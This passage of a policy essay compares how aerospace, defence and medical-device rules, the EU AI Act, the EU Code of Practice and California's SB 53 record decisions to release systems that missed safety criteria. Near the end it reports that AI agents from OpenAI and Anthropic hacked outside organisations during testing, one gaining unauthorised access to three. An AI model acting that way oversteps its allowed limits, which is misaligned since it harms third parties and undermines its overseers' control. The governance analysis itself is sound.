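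NASA knowingly accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits allowed, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. The investigators wrote that accepting the risk amounted to "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks". Someone with the authority to decide knew of the problem but misjudged how serious it was. In a letter to staff printed by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that earlier investigations had sometimes "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". An organisation can choose to accept a failure it can't explain, but the entry should state that the cause is unknown, because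 any estimate of how often the failure will recur is then close to a guess.

The same capsule also failed to meet a requirement that its propulsion system be able to bring it out of orbit after two failures. According to the investigation's findings, reproduced in SpaceQ (2026), the design had fallen short since early development, but nobody identified this until shortly before the crewed launch. Both uncrewed flights had therefore flown with the flaw undetected. Before the crewed launch, Klotz, in *NASA, Boeing Find, Address Starliner 'Design Vulnerability'*, reported what appears to be the same problem, along with a new procedure that restored a backup. The crewed flight therefore went ahead with a known gap and a compensating measure.

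NASA had formal ways to dissent by then, but one interviewee told the investigators that dissenting felt like "pushing a rock uphill". The Space Review adds that some staff thought they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. NASA and Boeing also had overlapping roles, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide. A field for recording dissent would not have solved either problem, and the entry "none" might mean only that people had given up objecting.

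### Defence: matching the signature to the risk

The US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), addresses who may sign. Engineers give each hazard one of four severity categories and one of five probability levels (a sixth is for hazards they have eliminated), and a matrix converts the pair into a risk level. The percentages below come from the standard's example scale and refer to the life of one item, such as a vehicle.

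| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

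Suppose a fuel leak could start a fire in an armoured vehicle and kill a crew member. The hazard counts as catastrophic because it could cause a death. If engineers estimate a 0.4% chance of such a fire over a vehicle's life, the fire's probability counts as occasional and the risk as high. Only the component acquisition executive, the most senior procurement official in the army, navy or air force, may accept a high risk.

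Under the standard, engineers must first try to remove the hazard, then change the design, then add safety devices, and rely on warnings and training last. They move the fuel line away from the engine and fit an automatic extinguisher, which lowers the estimate to 0.02%. The hazard's probability is now classed as remote and its risk as serious, so a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, may accept it. A representative of the soldiers who will use the vehicle must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The vehicle's programme manager may accept only medium and low risks. All this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard, and the hazard log records the original estimate, the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the acceptance.

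Under a rule like this, the product manager who thought 7 in 100 was close enough to 5 could not have approved a serious risk. The stale dashboard might still have gone unnoticed, because requiring a signature does nothing about a result that nobody has read.

The matrix also gives people a reason to argue about the estimate. Cutting the chance of a fire from 0.11% to 0.09% moves the decision to a lower-ranking official, while a further cut to 0.0002% does not change who decides. There is rarely enough evidence to settle such arguments. Even if 1,000 vehicles served their whole lives without a fire, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which counts as "occasional". The label "remote" can also make a risk sound smaller than it is. At 0.02% per vehicle, a fleet of 5,000 would have one fatal fire on average, and a good record would give that number to the person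 signing.

### Medical devices: benefits come last

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, focuses on the order of the manufacturer's steps. Before analysing the risks, the manufacturer writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards, estimates the risks and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls, checks that they work and evaluates the residual risk. It may weigh that risk against the device's benefits only if it still doesn't meet the criteria and further controls are impracticable.

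An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock when it detects a deadly heart rhythm, but it may also misread a harmless rhythm and shock the patient needlessly. Suppose the plan allows serious injuries from such shocks in at most 1 in 10,000 patients a year, and the estimated rate is still 3 in 10,000 after the detection software is improved. Making the device less sensitive would cut needless shocks, but the device would also miss some deadly rhythms. The manufacturer can then review clinical data to see whether the lives the device saves outweigh the injuries. If they don't, it has to consider changing the device or limiting it to patients who need it more. If it does neither, the risk remains unacceptable.

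The medical standard uses "benefit" to mean a benefit to health, so sales and launch dates don't count. This is narrower than the AI framework clause, which says a release's expected benefits may outweigh a failed benchmark. The medical standard also makes clear that the device missed its criterion, and it requires the manufacturer to try other controls before considering benefits.

The results go into a *risk management file*, which must let a reader trace each hazard to its analysis, its controls, the tests of those controls and the verdict on the remaining risk. The manufacturer also judges the device's overall residual risk, reviews the whole process before sale, and keeps collecting information afterwards in case it has to reopen a decision. Of the three systems, this one protects best against the dashboard error, because if the file identified versions, someone tracing the new model's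 risks to their evidence would find a test of the old model. But the file can trace only hazards that somebody has identified, and the standard lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable, so a manufacturer with lenient criteria would have a complete file that shows no missed criteria.

### Applying these rules to AI

Each of the three systems assigns someone to accept the risk, requires written reasons and provides for later review. They differ more over how senior that person must be. The defence standard ties seniority directly to the level of risk, while ISO 14971 leaves the manufacturer to specify in its plan who has authority. An AI developer could adopt all of this fairly easily, but some of what makes the rules work in these fields would be harder to reproduce.

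One difficulty is that AI developers often write the criteria they have to meet. Medical device manufacturers do too, but an outside body normally examines the evidence for riskier devices before they are sold. In defence and spaceflight, the customer sets most of the requirements and a contractor builds to them. Starliner showed that a customer can come to want the launch as much as the contractor does, but the two are still separate organisations. In an AI company, the same executives may approve the criterion, the test and the exception.

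AI criteria also change quickly. ISO has published three editions of its medical standard since 2000, while Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years. New versions may be improvements, but they make it harder to compare today's exception with the original limit, which NASA failed to do. A developer that changes a test could keep running the old one as well for a release or two, so that readers can tell whether a better result comes from a safer model or an easier test.

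The most serious problem is that nobody knows AI failure rates well enough to use a risk matrix with confidence. In the earlier test, 9 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded. If a success could cause harm that the defence standard would call critical, a rate of 0.9% per attempt would count as occasional and the risk as serious. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 60% chance of at least one success. That would count as frequent and the risk as high, so a more senior official would have to sign, even though the test result is the same. Neither figure gives the chance that anyone gets hurt, which also depends on how many people try and what they do with the answer.

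MIL-STD-882E recognises a similar problem with ordinary software, whose failure rates engineers usually can't predict from past data. It has them decide how thoroughly to test the software based on the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has. If the team skips the tests required for the most critical software, the programme manager must either pay for them or treat the software's contribution as a high risk, which needs acceptance at the highest level. ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer's plan to cover risks whose probability can't be estimated. An AI developer could similarly choose who must accept a risk based on the worst plausible harm, until it has evidence that the harm is unlikely. This would send more decisions to senior people, some unnecessarily, but it would prevent a product manager from keeping a decision at a lower level by guessing a low probability.

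## What EU law requires AI providers to write down

Under EU product law, which includes the rules on medical devices, a manufacturer must check its product against legal requirements, assemble a file proving that the product meets them, and sign a declaration before selling it. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, it sets a few broad duties and leaves the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice. Following either set of rules produces extensive documentation, but neither directly requires a company to record that a system missed a criterion and that a named person approved its release anyway.

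### The file for a high-risk system

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. The company's test plan allows the share of qualified applicants who are wrongly rejected to differ between men and women by at most 3 percentage points. The last test before launch finds a difference of 5 points. The company launches anyway, and two years later a national authority asks for the file.

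Article 9 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt measures against them. As in the US defence standard, design changes come first, and information and training for users come last. The provider must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. This helps an investigator, because the company must set its 3-point limit before anyone sees the 5-point result.

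After these measures, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement. It could be a product manager, a safety committee or an outside consultant, and none of them has to sign it. Unlike ISO 14971, Article 9 also has no separate stage for weighing benefits. If the company thought that faster hiring excused the 5-point gap, it could judge the risk acceptable on that basis without saying so, and a reader might never find out. Under one of the Act's recitals, providers should document and explain their choice of risk measures, but recitals only guide interpretation and do not create duties.

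Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The file should therefore contain the 5-point result with a date and a signature. The authority can use that report to show that somebody knew the result and when they knew it, but not that the tester knew the limit or that anyone entitled to decide had read the report.

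Annex IV requires providers to explain the main design choices and any trade-offs among the technical solutions they adopted to comply, which is the closest it comes to covering a decision. The company could explain there why it chose one ranking method over another. A decision to launch despite the gap fits less well, because it is hardly a way of complying. The documentation's stated purpose is to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies", so the provider has little reason to dwell on a test that went badly.

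Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The authority may be able to learn from this framework who was supposed to judge the 5-point gap, but not who actually judged it.

The file also includes an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the software meets the Act's requirements and gives the name and function of the person who signed it. The signature makes the company responsible for that claim, but it isn't evidence that the signer saw the test report or accepted the result.

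Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation and the EU declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. It does not list emails or minutes of launch meetings, though people often make release decisions by email or in those meetings. It also does not expressly require the provider to keep superseded versions of the technical documentation. A provider that rewrote its risk assessment after launch could therefore keep the listed documents for ten years even though they no longer showed what it believed at launch.

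The authority would therefore probably find the limit, the signed result, a statement that the residual risk was acceptable, a chart of responsibilities and a declaration. This file is much better than the one in the first hypothetical release, where nothing connected the test to the policy. The authority could prove that the software missed the limit and that a tester saw the result. It would still have to interview people to learn whether an authorised manager had accepted the gap, an unauthorised one had let it through, or no manager had noticed it.

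The Act has no waiver for systems that miss its substantive requirements. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system onto the market for a limited period before its formal assessment is complete, but the authority must first conclude that the system meets those requirements. A provider with reason to think its system falls short must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the 5-point gap breached a requirement, an entry reading "we know about this and are going ahead" would be a written admission. When authorities set a fine, they consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so a clear record could harm a company that knowingly accepted the gap more than one that overlooked it.

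### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts applications into folders by language might qualify, but the exemption never covers software that profiles people. Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

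Article 6(4) is the closest the high-risk rules come to requiring a decision record. It covers a single decision and requires the provider to write an assessment before launch. If the provider has no assessment, either nobody considered the question or somebody did and broke the rule by not writing it down. However, the article does not require the assessment to name its author, so an unsigned one could meet the duty.

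The exemption gives a company another way to reinterpret a criterion. Suppose the applicant software had not profiled anyone, and the legal team had decided, the day after the 5-point result, that the software only did preparatory work for a human recruiter. That conclusion might be right, but if the team knew the result, it also knew that the exemption would spare the company from having to deal with it. An authority should compare the date of the legal team's assessment with the dates on the test reports.

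### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the wording of Articles 9, 18 and 6(4) of the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) marks the additions and deletions in the full text of the Act. Article 11 now lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission will design. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also simplify parts of their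 quality management system, which previously only the very smallest firms could do. The contents of the form will determine whether small providers still have to file every signed test report.

The amendments also changed who can see a record and which law requires it. A provider that claims the Article 6 exemption must still write its assessment, but the public database no longer includes a summary of its grounds. The public can therefore see which exemption the provider relied on, but not why it thought the exemption applied. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Those articles include the accountability framework and the ten-year retention rule. AI in machinery now falls almost entirely under the machinery regulation, which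 the Commission must amend to include comparable requirements.

One amendment could reveal accepted weaknesses when a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". That would include any weakness the original provider had accepted, whatever it had written in its own files. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system has no such duty.

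The exemption for older systems may matter more than any of these requirements. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that has lawfully sold one unit by then may keep selling the same model. If the applicant software goes on sale in November 2027 and its design does not change, the company may never have to create the file described above. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption also gives companies a modest incentive to launch a weak system before the rules start.

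### The Code of Practice and its acceptance criteria

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 of the Act covers models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Their providers must evaluate the models, document their adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Omnibus did not affect enforcement of these duties, and providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

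The Code of Practice discusses accepting a risk at length, but Article 55 does not mention it. A company can choose not to sign the Code and show in another way that it complies with the Act. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

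The relevant part is the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk, and OpenAI has written one for the Code. Measure 4.1 requires the company to set out and justify its acceptance criteria in the framework. For most risks, these are measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must apply them with a *safety margin*, which allows for errors in testing, improvements in the model after the test and safeguards that fail.

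Under Measure 4.1, a company has to include the margin in its decision, so a result that falls within the margin is a miss. In the first hypothetical release, the limit was 5 dangerous answers per 100 restricted queries and the model gave 7. Suppose the developer had calculated that its other safeguards could cope with 8, and had set the limit at 5 to leave a margin of 3. The result would still be a miss, even though 7 is below 8. The margin is there because the test might be wrong. If testers had missed some effective prompts and the true figure was 2 points higher, the model would be giving 9 dangerous answers per 100, which is more than the safeguards could cope with.

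The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the company decides its size. A developer that cut the margin from 3 points to 1 would raise its limit to 7, and the same model would pass. The developer would have to record the change in an updated framework, with a version number, a date and an explanation of what had changed and why. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must receive the new version within five business days of its internal approval. If the company approved the change the day before launch, the AI Office might see it only after the model was on sale, but it could tell from the dates that the change was approved just before launch.

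This protection covers only changes to the text. If the policy team decided that the existing words "restricted queries" had always meant English queries, the text would stay the same and the company would have nothing to enter in the changelog, so an investigator would need to find the email to learn of the decision.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop a model, use it inside the company or sell it only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The measure also applies when a company can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, and it can require the company to withdraw a model already on the market.

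### The Model Report

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

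The list of conditions is particularly useful to someone investigating later. If the hypothetical developer had relied on account screening, it might have written that its justification would fail if more than 1 in 1,000 screened users turned out to have given a false identity. A company that had overlooked the test result would have no reason to write that, so the sentence would show that somebody had thought about the safeguard and how it might fail. It would also give the company a figure to check after launch.

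Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe how it decided, but "The safety committee reviewed the evaluation results and approved deployment" would seem to be enough. The company does not have to say who was on the committee, whether they had read the full results, what alternatives they considered or whether anyone objected. Measure 7.3 separately requires all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and the limitations of each safeguard. The AI Office could compare these results with the criteria in the company's framework and see that the system had missed one, even if the company never said so.

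Measure 7.7 gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. This is the Code's best protection against companies changing their reasons in hindsight, because the AI Office receives a dated copy around launch day. Staff could later add an update, but they could not replace that copy.

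Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, a near miss, a change in the model's capabilities or the discovery that an evaluation was badly wrong. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before it offers the changed version. Otherwise it must finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. Each update needs a changelog, a version number and a date. A signatory also sends an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

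In the dashboard case, staff might discover a month after launch that the report contained the old model's result. The update would correct the figure and explain why, which would be good evidence of an oversight at launch. But the Code does not require the company to record when it became aware of the mistake, so the update could look the same if someone had noticed it before launch and kept quiet.

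### Who decides, and who admits a breach

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and who supervises, monitors and checks that work. The Code presumes that an arrangement is sufficient if a board committee supervises and the executives who run activities such as research or product development manage the risks those activities create. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, monitors the process and must not run such activities. An internal auditor or someone similar reports on whether the arrangement works.

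The Code does not specify who has the authority to accept a risk. A company could follow Measure 8.1 and still leave it unclear whether the head of product, the chief risk officer or the board committee makes the final decision on a launch. The head of product is a likely candidate because they manage the risk, but they also have the most to gain from launching on time. Under the US defence standard, by contrast, the level of risk determines who may accept it. An AI company could remove the ambiguity by adding one sentence to its framework stating who makes the Measure 4.2 decision and who can overrule it.

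Under Measure 1.3, signatories assess their framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. This assessment is the only place in the Code where a company is supposed to write that it broke its own rules. It must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the previous assessment. If signatories see a risk of further breaches, they must also write a plan to prevent them.

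The word "reasons" is important because it prompts the company to distinguish a choice from a mistake. A company might write "We launched above the limit because we judged screening sufficient" or "because a dashboard showed the previous model's result", but it might write either one up to a year after the launch. If its head of safety knowingly broke the framework, the company would arguably have grounds for an immediate assessment, because someone in authority already knew. If only a product manager knew, the company might wait in good faith for the annual assessment.

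The assessment also stays inside the company unless somebody asks for it. Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office their framework and any updates, but doesn't mention the assessment. The AI Office therefore automatically gets the company's argument that the risk was acceptable, but has to request the assessment, where the company might admit that it wasn't.

### No place to record an accepted breach

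Together, these measures give a company no way to record that it found a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. A signatory that did this could report it as non-adherence or argue in the Model Report that the risk was acceptable after all.

Suppose the hypothetical developer had signed the Code. If its head of safety believed that account screening made up for the 7 in 100, the company would reassess the model with screening in place, conclude that the risk was acceptable and describe the screening in its Model Report. If the head of safety instead doubted the screening but approved the launch because a competitor was about to release a similar model, the company could hardly give that reason without admitting a breach. Its report would probably contain the same paragraph about screening, and an investigator could not tell from it whether the company had believed the risk was acceptable.

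An oversight could produce a similar document. With the stale dashboard, the Model Report would show 4 in 100, a comfortable pass. If the team lead had left the new test report unopened, the results section would omit the test, and only a reader who already knew about the test would notice. In all four cases, despite very different decisions or failures to decide, the provider would tell EU regulators that the risks were acceptable.

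The fines encourage companies to argue that a risk was acceptable rather than record a breach. An accurate record of a breach gives the AI Office evidence against the company, whereas a plausible argument may be impossible to disprove because the company wrote the criteria and ran the tests. Failing to follow the Code does not automatically break the law, because a provider may be able to show that it met Article 55 by other means, but few lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

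There is a reasonable case for leaving out exceptions. A regulator that provided a form for releasing unacceptably dangerous models would seem to permit their release, and the shuttle programme showed how easily one waiver leads to the next. The drafters allowed something like an exception where they thought it was safe. Under Measure 6.2, a company can replace a listed security safeguard with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the alternative in the Model Report. The drafters presumably left out an equivalent for unacceptable risk on purpose.

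Still, the Code could keep the ban on proceeding and also require each Model Report to list every acceptance criterion the model had failed in testing, with the date, the result and what changed before the company judged the risk acceptable. The hypothetical developer would then have to write that the model gave 7 dangerous answers per 100 three days before launch, and either that the company had added screening or that nothing had changed. This would make a knowing breach much harder to present as an ordinary pass, because the company would have to lie about a specific fact instead of exaggerating a judgement.

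### Key decisions, compiled on request

Measure 10.1 comes closest to requiring a decision log. Signatories must track the "processes, measures, and key decisions" involved in assessing and reducing systemic risk, so they can show the AI Office that they have followed the Code. A decision to release a model that had missed a criterion would surely count as key. A signatory with no record of that decision would therefore have failed to follow Measure 10.1.

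But the company need not collect this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This spares staff from copying every meeting note into a central file. It also means that lawyers might assemble the first connected account of a March launch in October, after an incident, from emails, minutes and people's memories. The emails would date from the time of the launch, but the account would be written later by lawyers who chose which emails to include. If the head of safety had approved the launch by phone, the lawyers would have only that person's recollection of the approval.

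The AI Office can reduce this problem by asking for the original dated messages along with the summary. It can also fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Both remedies depend on officials suspecting that something is missing, and an omission is harder to suspect when the company has never had to number its decisions.

Under the Code, companies have a clearer duty to preserve an old description of a model's architecture than their reasons for releasing the model. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep their descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market. The measure mentions key decisions in a later sentence, and it is unclear whether the ten-year requirement covers them. The Code's transparency chapter, which Zacherl also reproduces, requires companies to keep old versions of basic model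 documentation for ten years and protect them from unintended alterations.

Measure 9.2 requires signatories to report the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to a serious incident, which could include a decision to launch with a weak filter. But the required root cause analysis focuses on the model's outputs and on safeguards that failed, so a company could describe how an attacker got past the filter without mentioning that somebody had known it was weak. Signatories must keep the incident documentation for at least five years.

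The table below compares the eleven fields proposed earlier for a release record with what the Act requires for high-risk systems and what the Code requires for the most capable models.

| Field | High-risk systems | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion as it stood | Thresholds set before testing | Framework, with a dated changelog |
| Measured result | Signed and dated test reports | All evaluation results relevant to the risks |
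| Knowledge of the gap | The tester's signature | No requirement |
| Options considered | Trade-offs between technical solutions | No requirement |
| Reasons | Reasons for the main design choices | Detailed justification that the risks are acceptable |
| Dissent | No requirement | No requirement, though companies should allow staff to challenge decisions |
| Compensating measures | Description of the risk management system | Safeguards and their limitations |
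| Accepting authority | Chart of responsibilities; signed declaration | Chart of responsibilities; description of how the company decided |
| Date | Dates of tests and of the declaration | Dates of framework and report updates |
| Expiry | No requirement | None, but a new report every six months for the most capable models |
| Conditions that reopen the decision | Monitoring after sale | Conditions under which the justification would fail |

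Both sets of rules cover the technical evidence most thoroughly and cover least well what the decision-makers knew, what else they could have done and who disagreed. A company that wants its records to show whether it knowingly accepted a missed criterion or overlooked it will have to add those details itself.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

For the first year that Article 55 applied, the AI Office could ask providers for information but not compel them to give it. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Article 101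 allows fines for negligent as well as intentional infringements, so failing to notice an infringement is not a complete defence.

The Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. Those discussions may well improve safety, but outsiders can't know whether officials have asked who approved a particular release.

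The AI Office quickly began using its formal powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that in October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She did not mention how companies decide to release a model, although officials could ask about it under the same power.

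That power is being tested for the first time. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during testing. OpenAI's case is the Hugging Face incident described earlier. In Anthropic's case, a model gained access to three organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

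In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal proceedings could begin that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). So the AI Office has used its power to request information, but fines and recalls remain threats.

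The Omnibus gave it further powers that would help it investigate unwritten decisions. They cover AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can order the company to preserve documents, enter its premises, copy its records, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. An inspector could, for example, ask the head of safety about the phone call. However, officials can enter only premises in the EU, and the people who decide on most major releases work in California.

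It is also unclear how much of a model's history the AI Office can examine. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the two hacking incidents. Article 55 supports the opposite view, since it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could still ask why a company released a model and see the test results behind that decision. It would have much less power to ask why the company had kept running the model internally in the months before release, after the same bad test result.

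## What US law requires, and how federal agencies record waivers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, expressly covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU rules may not cover. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties below fall on *large frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained or begun training such a model and had group revenue above $500 million the year before.

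The law covers *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A model that answers questions about nerve agents could pose such a risk, but biased hiring software would not.

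Information doesn't count if people can already find it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a chemistry textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

### How a company's own policy becomes binding

A large developer must write a frontier safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that puts these processes into practice.

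SB 53 does not itself limit what a model may do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The law also lets each company decide who may accept a risk.

But once a company has published a limit, missing it can be illegal. If the company's framework included the limit in the first hypothetical release (fewer than 5 dangerous answers per 100) and allowed no exceptions, launching with 7 would violate state law. It would be a violation whether the head of safety had approved the launch or nobody had opened the test report.

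Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum for comparable models is 3%. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If the policy team rewrote the limit the day before launch to cover only English queries, the public might not find out until four weeks after the model went on sale. As with the EU Code, reinterpreting the existing words might not count as a change. A watchdog has already alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this and calls the relevant language in its framework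 ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

### What the company publishes and what it sends to the state

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps the company took to fulfil its framework. Many companies already publish similar information in a *system card*, a document describing a model and its tests, and the law lets them put the required summaries there.

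An investigator could compare these results with the published framework, as the AI Office can with a Model Report, but California requires only summaries. A company might write that its safeguards "performed strongly across chemical and biological evaluations" and leave out the figure of 7 in 100. The law does not require the company to list the criteria the model missed, say who approved the release or give that person's reasons.

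The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, but they could still help the state establish what a company knew. For example, if a June summary described a dangerous weakness in a model released in August, it would be strong evidence that the company knew of the weakness before the release.

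Companies need only summarise assessments they have made, and they don't have to report that they made none. If a company sends no summary one quarter, officials would have to compare that with its framework, which must describe how it assesses risks from internal use.

SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the only retention period the law sets for developers, and it covers only information from documents the company published. It would not cover the head of safety's reasons if they were in a separate memo or were never written down.

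### False statements and good faith

SB 53 forbids a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has followed its framework, about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. An exception covers statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception late, in the same round of amendments that reduced the penalty.

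Suppose the hypothetical company's transparency report states that the model met every criterion in the framework. In the stale dashboard case, whoever wrote the report did so in good faith, because they believed the model had given 4 dangerous answers per 100. A court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish the figure without checking which model it came from. Good faith would be much harder to argue if the team lead had asked colleagues not to open the new test report.

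The head of safety knew about the 7 in 100. The company might reply that account screening made up the difference and that the framework allowed this. To use the exception, it would need to show that it reasonably believed this when it published the statement. A note written on the day of the phone call would be good evidence, but a recollection from a year later would be easy to challenge. The exception therefore gives a company some reason to write down an honest judgement that might turn out to be wrong.

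The product manager's case is harder to judge, because one employee knew about the miss but the people who wrote the transparency report did not, and the law does not specify whose good faith counts.

The exception applies only to a company's statement about its model, so releasing the model could still lead to a penalty. A company that sincerely believed its model had passed could avoid a penalty for saying so but still face one for breaching its framework. A company that knew its model had not passed could be penalized for both the false statement and the breach.

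### Whether a company must admit a departure

SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to announce that it has knowingly departed from its framework. The transparency report must cover steps the company took to fulfil the framework, not steps it skipped. The EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to at least record their breaches, and the reasons for them, in an internal assessment.

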